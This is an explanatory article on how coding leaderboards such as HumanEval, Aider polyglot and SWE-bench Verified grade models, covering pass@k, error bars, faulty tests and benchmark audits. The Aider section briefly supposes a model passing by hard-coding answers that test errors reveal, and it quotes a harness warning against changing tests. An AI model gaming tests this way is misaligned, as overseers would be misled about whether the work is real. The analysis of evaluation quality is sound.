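# Coding Leaderboards for Language Models: What Aider, SWE-bench and Their Successors Measure and Leave Out

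## How a coding benchmark turns programs into a ranking

A coding leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and programming assistants, by the share of programming tasks they solve. Each leaderboard uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. The tasks may be short exercises or, as in SWE-bench, bug reports from real software projects. AI companies quote the scores when they release a model, and engineers look them up when choosing one.

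A general leaderboard is a sensible place to start for everyday programming, but it is less clear how far the ranking helps someone whose work is specialised. In formal verification, for example, the programmer delivers code together with a machine-checked proof that the code is correct on every input. Whether a high rank predicts anything about that kind of work depends on what the score measures, which depends on how the benchmark runs and grades a program.

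### One task, from prompt to verdict

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, is small enough to show all the parts of a coding benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Each problem, or *task*, contains the opening line of a function, an English description (the docstring), a reference solution and a handful of tests. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to many published problems. The presence of tasks or solutions in a model's training data is called contamination.

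Task 58 in the file that OpenAI published is typical. The *prompt*, meaning the text the model receives, names a function `common` that takes two lists, gives the instruction "Return sorted unique common elements for two lists", and adds two worked examples. The model has to write the rest. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, printed an answer by the chatbot ChatGPT, which in simplified form looks like this:

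```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The task comes with four tests. Three of them are:

```python
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
```

The remaining test has the same form but uses longer lists. Each line runs the function on one input and compares the result with the expected output. Two of the four tests repeat the worked examples from the prompt. ChatGPT's function passes all four, so it counts as a solution.

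The *harness* is the software that carries this out. It builds the prompt, sets how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use, cuts the output off at the right place (Codex would otherwise go on to write more functions), and runs the result. Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer and the network, because code from a model can do damage. The *oracle* is whatever determines whether an answer is right, which here is the four tests and elsewhere may be a human reviewer. The *pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the oracle accepts the model's answer, and the leaderboard sorts models by it.

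In 2021, many researchers still graded a model's program by how much its text overlapped with a reference solution, instead of running tests to check what the program does. Overlap is unreliable because programs that look quite different can do the same thing, and changing one character can change what a program does. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's answers with BLEU, a popular overlap measure, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

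### Several attempts: pass@k

A language model usually writes a different program each time it receives the same prompt, so a score has to specify the number of attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. Most leaderboards that give a model one attempt report pass@1.

The direct way to estimate pass@k is to draw k programs per task and see if any passes, but the result jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number of programs, n, counted the c that passed, and computed

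pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k programs out of the n contains only failures, so one minus the fraction is the chance that it contains at least one success. If there are fewer than k failures, every selection contains a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

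Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for a task and c = 3 of them pass. Then pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five programs, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Estimating pass@5 directly from the 30% success rate, as 1 − 0.7⁵, gives only 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased. It amounts to putting each program back before drawing the next, so the same failure can come up twice.

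The largest Codex model's score rose from 28.8% at k = 1 to 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100. The score at k = 100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs is correct, and a programmer who has not written tests cannot. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the tasks when the benchmark's own tests were used to choose among 100 programs, but 44.5% when the chosen program was the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability.

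The pass@k formula also assumes that attempts are independent. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) evaluated models on several sets of quantum-programming tasks, and in one set each new attempt built on the earlier ones. They pointed out that the resulting pass@k describes that sequence of attempts and is not comparable to a figure from independent draws.

### The margin of error

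A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggested treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool, in the way that a pollster treats respondents. The pass rate p on n tasks then has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool, of

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

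Here n is now the number of tasks. About 95% of the time, the pool's true score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score. The table applies this to HumanEval's 164 tasks and to two task counts common on current leaderboards.

| Tasks | Pass rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 50% | 3.9 points | 42.3% to 57.7% |
| 225 | 88% | 2.2 points | 83.8% to 92.2% |
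| 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, which is a lot of work when each one needs a working test environment. The formula can also underestimate the error, because it assumes the tasks are unrelated. Miller found that the true error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times as large as the simple formula gives. Programming tasks from the same code repository could plausibly behave similarly.

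Rerunning the benchmark does not remove this uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, the variation in a model's answers to the same task across runs, from *data noise*, which comes from the selection of tasks. Averaging over many runs reduces only the prediction noise. Wang gives the example of two models whose answers never change between runs and who get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Every rerun reproduces the two-question gap, but a different set of 100 questions would typically shift either score by about five. A leaderboard whose error bars come only from repeated runs therefore understates the uncertainty.

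#### Comparing two models

The natural way to compare two models is to subtract one total from the other. If the two scores are treated as independent, their squared standard errors add, so the difference is less certain than either score. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 385, a lead of 3 percentage points. Under that assumption, the standard error of the lead is 2.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

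But the two models worked on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks would have raised both scores and left the lead roughly where it was. Comparing them task by task, which statisticians call a paired comparison, takes advantage of this: tasks that both models solve, or both fail, drop out, and only the disagreements count. Say that A alone solves 30 tasks and B alone solves 15. The lead is still 15 tasks, or 3 points, but its standard error falls to about 1.3 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6, which excludes zero. If A alone had solved 80 and B alone 65, with the same totals, the standard error would be 2.4 points and pairing would have gained very little. In Miller's notation,

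Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is large when the models find the same tasks easy and the same tasks hard.

Real models mostly fall between these two cases. Wang compared a very large number of pairs and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. By that rule, two models near 80% on 500 tasks need to be about 3.5 points apart for the gap to be detectable, and two models near 88% on 225 tasks need to be about 4.2 points apart. Averaging several runs can lower the threshold considerably. For HumanEval, with models around 50%, Wang puts the smallest detectable gap at 11 points when comparing single-run totals, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

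A reader can do this only if the leaderboard publishes its results task by task. A single ranked column can't show the error, because each pair of models has its own. Few benchmark makers do any of this. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

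This problem is most serious at the top of the ranking. Seefried and colleagues compared the two best models on each of five quantum-programming test sets. On the hard version of a HumanEval-style set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.1%. Taken alone, a paired gap of that size would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But fifteen models form 105 pairs, and with that many comparisons a few large gaps will occur by chance. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the five gaps between first and second place was statistically significant.

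### Wrong verdicts

Everything above assumes that the oracle's verdicts are correct. An oracle can make two kinds of error that averaging can't correct: accepting a wrong solution (a *false positive*) and rejecting a right one (a *false negative*).

ChatGPT's `common` is a false positive. The function sorts the shared elements correctly, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set, and Python sets do not preserve order. With the numbers in the four tests, the elements happen to come out sorted. Given [6, 8, 1] as both arguments, the function returns [8, 1, 6] in the standard Python interpreter.

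Liu and colleagues found that input with EvalPlus, a system they built to generate extra tests. For each HumanEval task, ChatGPT first read the reference solution and proposed about 30 difficult inputs. A program then made small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or repeating a list item, for up to an hour or until it had a thousand more. EvalPlus runs the candidate and the reference solution on every input and compares the outputs. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests, 764 per task on average. Almost every score fell:

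| Model (one attempt) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

GPT-4's drop of 20 tasks out of 164 is solid evidence because the tasks and programs stayed the same, and each newly rejected program comes with a specific input on which its output disagrees with the reference. The change in order is weaker evidence. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, moved from behind ChatGPT to ahead of it, but its new lead is six tasks, and WizardCoder's lead over ChatGPT is two. With a standard error of almost 4 points on each score, these leads are too small to establish which of the three models programs best, but the change does show that the published order depended on which bugs the original tests missed. A better oracle doesn't need an enormous number of tests. About 16 well-chosen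 tests per task lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, which is most of the drop that the full test set produced.

False negatives come from tests that check for something the prompt did not specify, or from a faulty reference solution. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, 11% of the total. One, for a function that checks dates, is missing a pair of brackets and so treats 31 December 1999 as invalid. None of the original tests included such a date, so the bug had no effect on them. But EvalPlus treats the reference's output as correct and would have failed every model that handled the date properly, so the team rewrote and retested all the reference solutions before using them. If a docstring does not say how to treat negative numbers, a model's program may handle one reasonably and still fail, so the team also wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the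 tasks and discarded generated inputs that violated them.

The effect can be far larger than any gap between models. In one group of tasks in a new quantum-programming benchmark, the tests checked quantities that the prompts didn't specify. When Seefried and colleagues removed those checks, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on the same programs rose from 0% to 94.1%. Someone will investigate when a strong model scores zero, but a fault that wrongly failed every model on 5% of the tasks would probably go unnoticed.

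HumanEval is no longer much use for ranking strong models. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top models now exceed 90% on it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes even HumanEval+ as near its ceiling and probably contaminated, useful only as a link to older results. A model that scores 97% on HumanEval fails only five tasks, and with a benchmark this old, it would be worth checking whether the model is at fault in those five. A small, old benchmark can still reveal that a model has gone badly wrong. Participants in a workshop described in the first paper compared sets of around 200 tasks to "smoke tests", or to opinion polls that can detect a landslide but not a close race.

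### Measuring the right thing

Even a precise score from a faultless oracle may have low *construct validity*, which is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is taken to measure. Bean and colleagues break the question into a chain: a phenomenon (say, skill at programming), a task that stands in for it (completing a short Python function), a metric (pass@1), and a claim (model A is the better programmer). HumanEval's chain is weakest at the task, since professional programmers spend little of their day completing isolated ten-line functions. This weakness is common. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the articles offered any evidence of validity. One way to look for such evidence is to compare rankings. If benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge measure distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank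 models more alike than a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. For capabilities such as these, the rankings often agreed just as strongly across categories as within them. The benchmarks may fail to isolate the abilities they are named for, or models that are good at one thing may tend to be good at the rest. If the second explanation is right, almost any strong benchmark result would carry over to verification to some extent, but a coding score would contain less information about coding in particular than its name suggests.

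A proof checker can serve as the oracle instead of test cases. The task then has a *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. For `common`, it could be that for all lists l1 and l2, each element of the result is smaller than the next, and a value occurs in the result exactly when it occurs in both l1 and l2. The programmer or the model writes the function and a *proof* that it meets the specification, in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. An accepted proof covers every possible input, including [6, 8, 1], so ChatGPT's version could not pass. Liu and colleagues called this the ideal in 2023 but considered a general verifier for arbitrary benchmark problems too hard to build. The proof guarantees only that the program meets the specification. If the specification for `common` did not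 require every shared value to appear, a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. A correct program also fails if nobody finds the proof. But users can run the checker too, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is useful, which is seldom true when the only oracle is a hidden test suite. The vericoding benchmark grades models this way, on code and proof together. On a smaller scale, a project listed in Reservoir, the package index for Lean, redoes HumanEval's tasks in Lean 4 to try out the language as a verification tool. According to the project's description, most solutions need lemmas (small auxiliary theorems) that Lean's core library lacks, so whoever writes the solution has to add them.

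## Aider polyglot: editing files to solve 225 exercises

The HumanEval harness extracts a function from the model's reply and runs it. A programming assistant must also edit existing files. The benchmarks for Aider, an open-source assistant that runs in a terminal, include this step, and its developer, Paul Gauthier, publishes the results as a leaderboard. In the blog post *Aider*, Willison (2024) explains that the tool first sends the model a concise map of the project's files along with the programmer's prompt. The model can then request particular files, and Aider writes the model's changes into the project.

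### The first 133 exercises

Gauthier built the first benchmark in 2023 to decide what format a model should use to write its changes. OpenAI had just introduced function calling, in which a model returns structured data instead of ordinary text, and Gauthier expected to switch to it. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* used 133 Python exercises from Exercism, a website where people practise programming.

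Models did worse when they returned code through function calls. Every model did best with the simplest method, returning a complete new copy of the file as plain text. Format affected the results at least as much as the choice between two versions of a model. On the first attempt, the February 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 46% when it returned whole files and 30% when it returned only the changed passages. The June version scored 39% and about 19%. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* suggests that function calls did worse because a program inside a JSON string needs a backslash before every quotation mark, and one slip can break the code.

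Gauthier also ran one model ten times on all 133 exercises. OpenAI's service gave varying answers to identical requests, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and some exercises passed on one run and failed on the next. The total changed little, which suggests that prediction noise is small, but repeated runs on the same exercises don't measure data noise, the variation that comes from which exercises are chosen.

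### Choosing the exercises that models failed

The exercises were short, and models were getting good at them. A sample record in Aider's instructions for running the benchmark shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scoring 77.4% in July 2024. (The record lists 225 exercises, but the run predates the set of that size, and 77.4% is 103 out of 133.) In December 2024, Aider (2024) published a replacement, the polyglot benchmark, with exercises from Exercism's public collections for C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The set consists of the 225 exercises that at most three of seven leading models had solved, according to *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, a page on LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results. Aider wanted top models to score between 5% and 50%.

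Selecting exercises this way keeps a benchmark hard, but it is unfair to the seven models. On the runs used for the selection, their average score on the chosen exercises can't exceed 3/7, or about 43%. Models that weren't used in the selection have no such limit.

An artificial example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose eight equally good models can each solve 60% of a large pool of exercises, independently of the others. If the benchmark keeps only the exercises that at most three of the first seven can solve, those seven average 37% on it. The eighth still scores 60%, because its failures didn't affect the selection. Real models largely agree about which exercises are hard, so the actual distortion must be much smaller than 23 points. Some of it would also disappear if the seven took the test again, since a few of their failures were bad luck. Even so, comparing one of the seven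 with a later model makes progress look faster than it was.

Choosing exercises because models failed them also tends to keep faulty ones. If the instructions are misleading, or a test rejects correct programs, most models will fail and the exercise will qualify. OpenAI's GPT-5 later solved all but 27 of the polyglot exercises, which limits how many could be faulty in this way.

### One exercise from start to finish

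One example in Steel.dev's *Aider*, a page that copies and explains the official table, is a poker exercise with the instruction "Pick the best hand(s) from a list of poker hands." The model receives this instruction, a file with an unfinished function, and some general rules, but can't see the tests. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* reproduces the rules, which require the model to keep existing function names and use only standard libraries.

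Suppose the model writes a program that treats the ace only as a high card. Aider saves the program to the file and runs the tests, and one of them fails because ace, two, three, four, five is also a straight. The harness then sends the model the error output with the message "The tests are correct, don't try and change them." The model might reply with this edit, in which 14 stands for the ace:

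```
poker.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    straight = ranks == list(range(ranks[0], ranks[0] + 5))
=======
    straight = (ranks == list(range(ranks[0], ranks[0] + 5))
                or ranks == [2, 3, 4, 5, 14])
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Aider looks for the upper passage in the file and replaces it with the lower one. If the model has misquoted the code, Aider may find nothing to replace, and then it cannot apply even a correct fix. After the edit, the harness runs the tests again. The exercise counts as solved if every test passes on the first or second attempt.

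The second attempt adds a lot to the score. In Aider's own run of GPT-5, the model solved 117 exercises (52.0%) at the first attempt and 198 (88.0%) after the second, repairing three quarters of its initial failures. The headline figure therefore mostly measures how well a model codes when it can see the test results once and fix its errors. It is not pass@2 in the sense of two independent tries, nor is it pass@1, although another tracker, AI Stats' *Aider polyglot*, labels OpenAI's 88% as pass@1.

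Gauthier justified the second attempt by arguing that an exercise's instructions may be imprecise about what its tests require, and that most human programmers would also fail some tests at first. This is a sensible remedy for the false negatives discussed above, since an unstated requirement shows up in the error message. But the tests that guide the repair also decide the result, so a model could in principle pass by hard-coding the answers that the errors reveal, without solving the general problem.

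### Formats, costs and pairs of models

Each entry in the table names an edit format. With *whole*, the model returns the full file. Aider's *Editing format* describes this as the easiest for a model, but it takes many more tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for), and a long file may not fit. With *diff*, the model returns search-and-replace blocks like the one above. *Diff-fenced* moves the file name inside the block's opening and closing marks. According to 0bserver07's summary of Aider's documentation, it is mainly for Google's Gemini models, which often got the ordinary layout wrong.

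Aider added another format, *udiff*, because GPT-4 Turbo tended to leave out code and put a comment in its place. The 133 exercises seldom triggered this, since most needed only a few dozen lines, so Aider built a separate refactoring benchmark designed to trigger it. Asking for changes in *udiff*, a simplified version of the "unified diff" format that programmers have long used, made these omissions about three times less common.

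The test is therefore not quite the same for every model. Each model is run with a format that suits it, as a user would run it, so the score measures the model and the format together.

The *format accuracy* column gives the percentage of exercises on which the model kept to its format. Next to it is the cost of the whole run in dollars. The labels "high", "medium" and "low" refer to reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. These entries come from Aider's data file and Steel.dev's copy:

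| Entry | Solved | Format accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 88.0% | 91.6% | $29.08 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 86.7% | 88.4% | $17.69 |
| o3-pro (high) | 84.9% | 97.8% | $146.32 |
| o3 (high) | 81.3% | 94.7% | $21.23 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 81.3% | 86.7% | $10.37 |
| o3 (high) + GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 100% | $17.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (Reasoner) | 74.2% | 97.3% | $1.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 41.8% | 79.1% | $0.74 |

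GPT-5 at high effort solved the most exercises in this table, 31 more than DeepSeek's model, but it sent at least one malformed reply on 19 exercises, while DeepSeek's did so on six. Someone building an automatic tool, with nobody watching to catch a failed edit, may care more about malformed replies than a typical user does.

The costs are more informative than much of the ranking. o3-pro cost five times as much as GPT-5 and solved slightly fewer exercises. Running GPT-5 at high effort instead of medium solved three more exercises and cost another $11. DeepSeek's model solved 84% as many exercises as GPT-5 for less than a twentieth of the cost, but it took 291 seconds per exercise, compared with 194 for GPT-5. These costs are based on prices on the day of each run, and AI companies change their prices often.

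A leaderboard entry with two names describes a pair of models working in what Aider calls architect mode, where one plans the change and the other writes the edit. Its score is little guide to how either model would do alone. The method can save money. Willison's *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took first place in February 2025 with 64.9%, at a cost of $36.83. DeepSeek R1 paired with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved two fewer exercises, for $13.29. Pairing doesn't always help, though. OpenAI's o3 scored lower with GPT-4.1 as its editor than on its own, although the pair's edits were always well formed.

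### From 62% to 88% in eight months

Top scores soon passed 50%, the intended upper limit for the new benchmark. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 62%. DeepSeek V3 was then second with 48.4%, according to Willison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64.9% in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3, released in April, reached 81.3%. o3-pro, released in June, raised the record to 84.9%, and GPT-5 raised it to 88.0% in August.

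The 26-point rise is far too large to be noise. Since o1 and GPT-5 were tested on the same 225 exercises, it is good evidence that models became better at this kind of work, or at least at these exercises. Individual scores are less reliable. DeepSeek V3 originally ranked second, ahead of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI, which takes its data from Aider's table, now lists the Claude model at 52%. A later run of the Claude model presumably replaced the first and moved it ahead of DeepSeek V3.

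Results from different testers can disagree by more than that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 88.0% for GPT-5, and Aider's run about two weeks later gave the same score. For o3, the two sources differ by less than two points. But OpenAI reported 58.2% for o4-mini, a smaller model, while Aider's table has 72.0%. Both runs used high reasoning effort and the diff format. The difference is 31 exercises, which is very unlikely to be chance, so something in the set-up must have differed, and the announcement doesn't explain what. A company's own score for a new model is therefore hard to compare with a row in Aider's table.

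This has become a practical problem because Aider's table is out of date. A copy of the project's repository from 23 December 2025 has no results newer than two runs of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on 3 October. The copy includes settings for using Aider with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but no scores for them. In June 2026, Steel.dev's copy of the table still had GPT-5 in first place and no model newer than DeepSeek's in the top 15, so 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra were missing. The tool's package page, Aider's *AI Pair Programming in Your Terminal*, still recommends Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini.

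Trackers fill gaps in the official table with figures of uncertain origin. The *AI benchmarks* page on There's AI For That ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first with 89.4%, a result the official table doesn't contain. The same page says the benchmark measures "whole-file edit accuracy", which is wrong for nearly all the leading entries. The 89.4% figure is at most a reason to test the model.

### How much a lead of 3.1 points means

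GPT-5 solved 198 exercises and o3-pro solved 191. CodeSOTA's *GPT-5 Leads Aider Polyglot at 88%* calls this "a clear lead". The formula from the previous section gives the standard error of the difference, with the two scores treated as independent:

SE = √(0.880 × 0.120 / 225 + 0.849 × 0.151 / 225) ≈ 0.032

That is 3.2 points, slightly more than the 3.1-point lead. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −3.2 to 9.4 points, so o3-pro could be the better model.

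A paired comparison might settle the question. If GPT-5 solved everything that o3-pro solved and seven more, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points and the lead would be convincing. If the two models failed on entirely different exercises, the standard error would be 3.5 points and pairing would not help. Aider's data file has only the totals, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The lead is also smaller than the 4.2 points that Wang's rule of thumb requires.

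By that standard, the top three entries in the table above are tied, and an engineer could reasonably choose among them by price. GPT-5's 13.8-point lead over DeepSeek's model is large enough to distinguish the two.

### Where the score helps

The benchmark suits Aider users very well because its harness is the tool they work with. A high score means that Aider can usually apply the model's edits and that the model can use a failed test to correct its code. The score should also give some indication of how the model performs in similar assistants. Willison called the benchmark a favourite among independent ones, partly because Gauthier was quick to test new models. He no longer is, but the benchmark's independence is still valuable, as the o4-mini discrepancy shows. Gauthier sells none of the models in the table. The harness is public, each result comes with its settings and the exact version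 of the code, and outsiders can submit results. Anyone who wants a score for a missing model can run the 225 exercises, which cost less than $30 for most of the entries above.

The score supports only the claim that a model reliably makes small edits in a known format when it has clear instructions and one round of test results. Each exercise is a small, self-contained problem in one language, and the harness specifies which files to change, so CodeSOTA is wrong to say that the benchmark evaluates how models handle "actual codebases" with "cross-language dependencies". The project map that Aider makes for its users, which matters most in a large repository, is of little use here. The rules also forbid outside libraries, though much professional work consists of using them correctly. Nobody reads the code to check whether it is clear or safe to maintain. When requirements are imprecise, the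 tests settle what was meant, but a programmer with a vague request from a customer has no such tests.

The exercises are also public, along with many people's solutions. Gauthier wrote that all of the first set was probably part of the model's "original training data", and the polyglot set comes from the same website, so a model may remember some of the answers.

The second attempt is probably the part of the benchmark most relevant to formal verification, because people who write machine-checked proofs also spend much of their time repairing work that a computer has rejected. GPT-5's score rose from 52% on the first attempt to 88% after the second, which shows that it can make good use of error messages in ordinary programming. But none of the 225 exercises requires a specification or a proof, so the table doesn't show whether a model could have proved its program correct.

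## SWE-bench Verified: real bug reports graded by hidden tests

Someone who maintains a large project usually starts with a user's complaint and has to find the relevant code, whereas an Exercism exercise gives clear instructions and names the file to edit. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the SWE-bench benchmark from such complaints about 12 popular Python projects hosted on GitHub. GitHub calls a bug report or feature request an *issue*. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers merge or reject.

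### From pull request to task

The team collected about 90,000 pull requests. It kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, since those contributors had probably added a test for the fix. It then ran each remaining pull request's tests on the code before and after the fix. It kept a task if the project installed and ran without errors and at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

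For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The model produces a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The *pass-to-pass* tests already pass and should still pass after the change. The model solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. The reference solution is the *gold patch*, the human-written change that the maintainers merged.

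A simple task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issue reports that a function called `kernS` crashes on a particular expression, and the fail-to-pass test runs the function on that expression:

```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The pass-to-pass tests then check that the patch has not broken other behavior they cover. The median task has 51 of them, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often determines whether the bug counts as fixed.

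Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved only 1.96% of the tasks. Part of the problem was the harness. A whole repository was too long for a model to read, so a keyword search picked the files, and in almost half of the tasks the search found none of the files that the gold patch changed. When given exactly those files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%.

Current models work as *agents*, running commands, opening files and trying out their own changes over many steps. The choice of harness still has a large effect, so scores from different set-ups are hard to compare, as with Aider's table. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) note that GPT-4o scored 23% in one harness and 33.2% in another. A version of DeepSeek R1 scored 33% in Epoch AI's tests, while DeepSeek reported 57.6%.

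### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

OpenAI suspected that many of the 2,294 tasks were unfair. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test passes only if the function warns that the setting will be removed, using the exact words that contributors agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see.

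OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task independently, rating how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution, both on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3, along with any that had another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3%, which left about 540. It selected 500 of these, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

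GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a smaller share of long tasks, which alone would raise scores, but scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. This supports OpenAI's view that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

The review did much less to catch tests that would accept bad solutions. The developers rated whether the tests would reject good ones, but they could report the opposite problem only in a free-text comment.

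### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

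| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI audited and 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the true number of faulty tasks may be higher. However, o3 solved those 362 reliably, so any overly strict tests among them did not keep it from passing.

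A model that solved everything except the 82 faulty tasks would score 83.6%, slightly above the record at the time, so the benchmark itself was plausibly causing much of the slowdown. A model could still score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and the company suspects that the model's training data included details of the solutions.

#### A function name that nobody mentioned

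Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In one task, a user reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes that declare what kind of value a variable holds. For an argument declared as `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

Whoever wrote the gold patch put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name:

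```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

A model can produce the right diagram using a function with a different name, or without adding a function at all. Python will then stop with an error at this line, before running any test in the file. The name `get_annotation` does not appear in the issue, so a model can pass only by guessing it or reproducing it from training data.

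#### Three fixes for the price of one

SymPy's `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, x = 0 is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17.

The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues, and according to its summary, the function now supports composite moduli (values of p that are not prime). The task description includes only the issue about the missing zero, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

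Both tasks had passed the 2024 review. A single rating of 2 would have removed them, so all three developers must have missed the faults or considered them minor. Reading an issue alongside its tests is evidently an unreliable way to find even fairly obvious mismatches.

### Why estimates of the fault rate differ

In June 2025, eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, reviewed 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 30 of them are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

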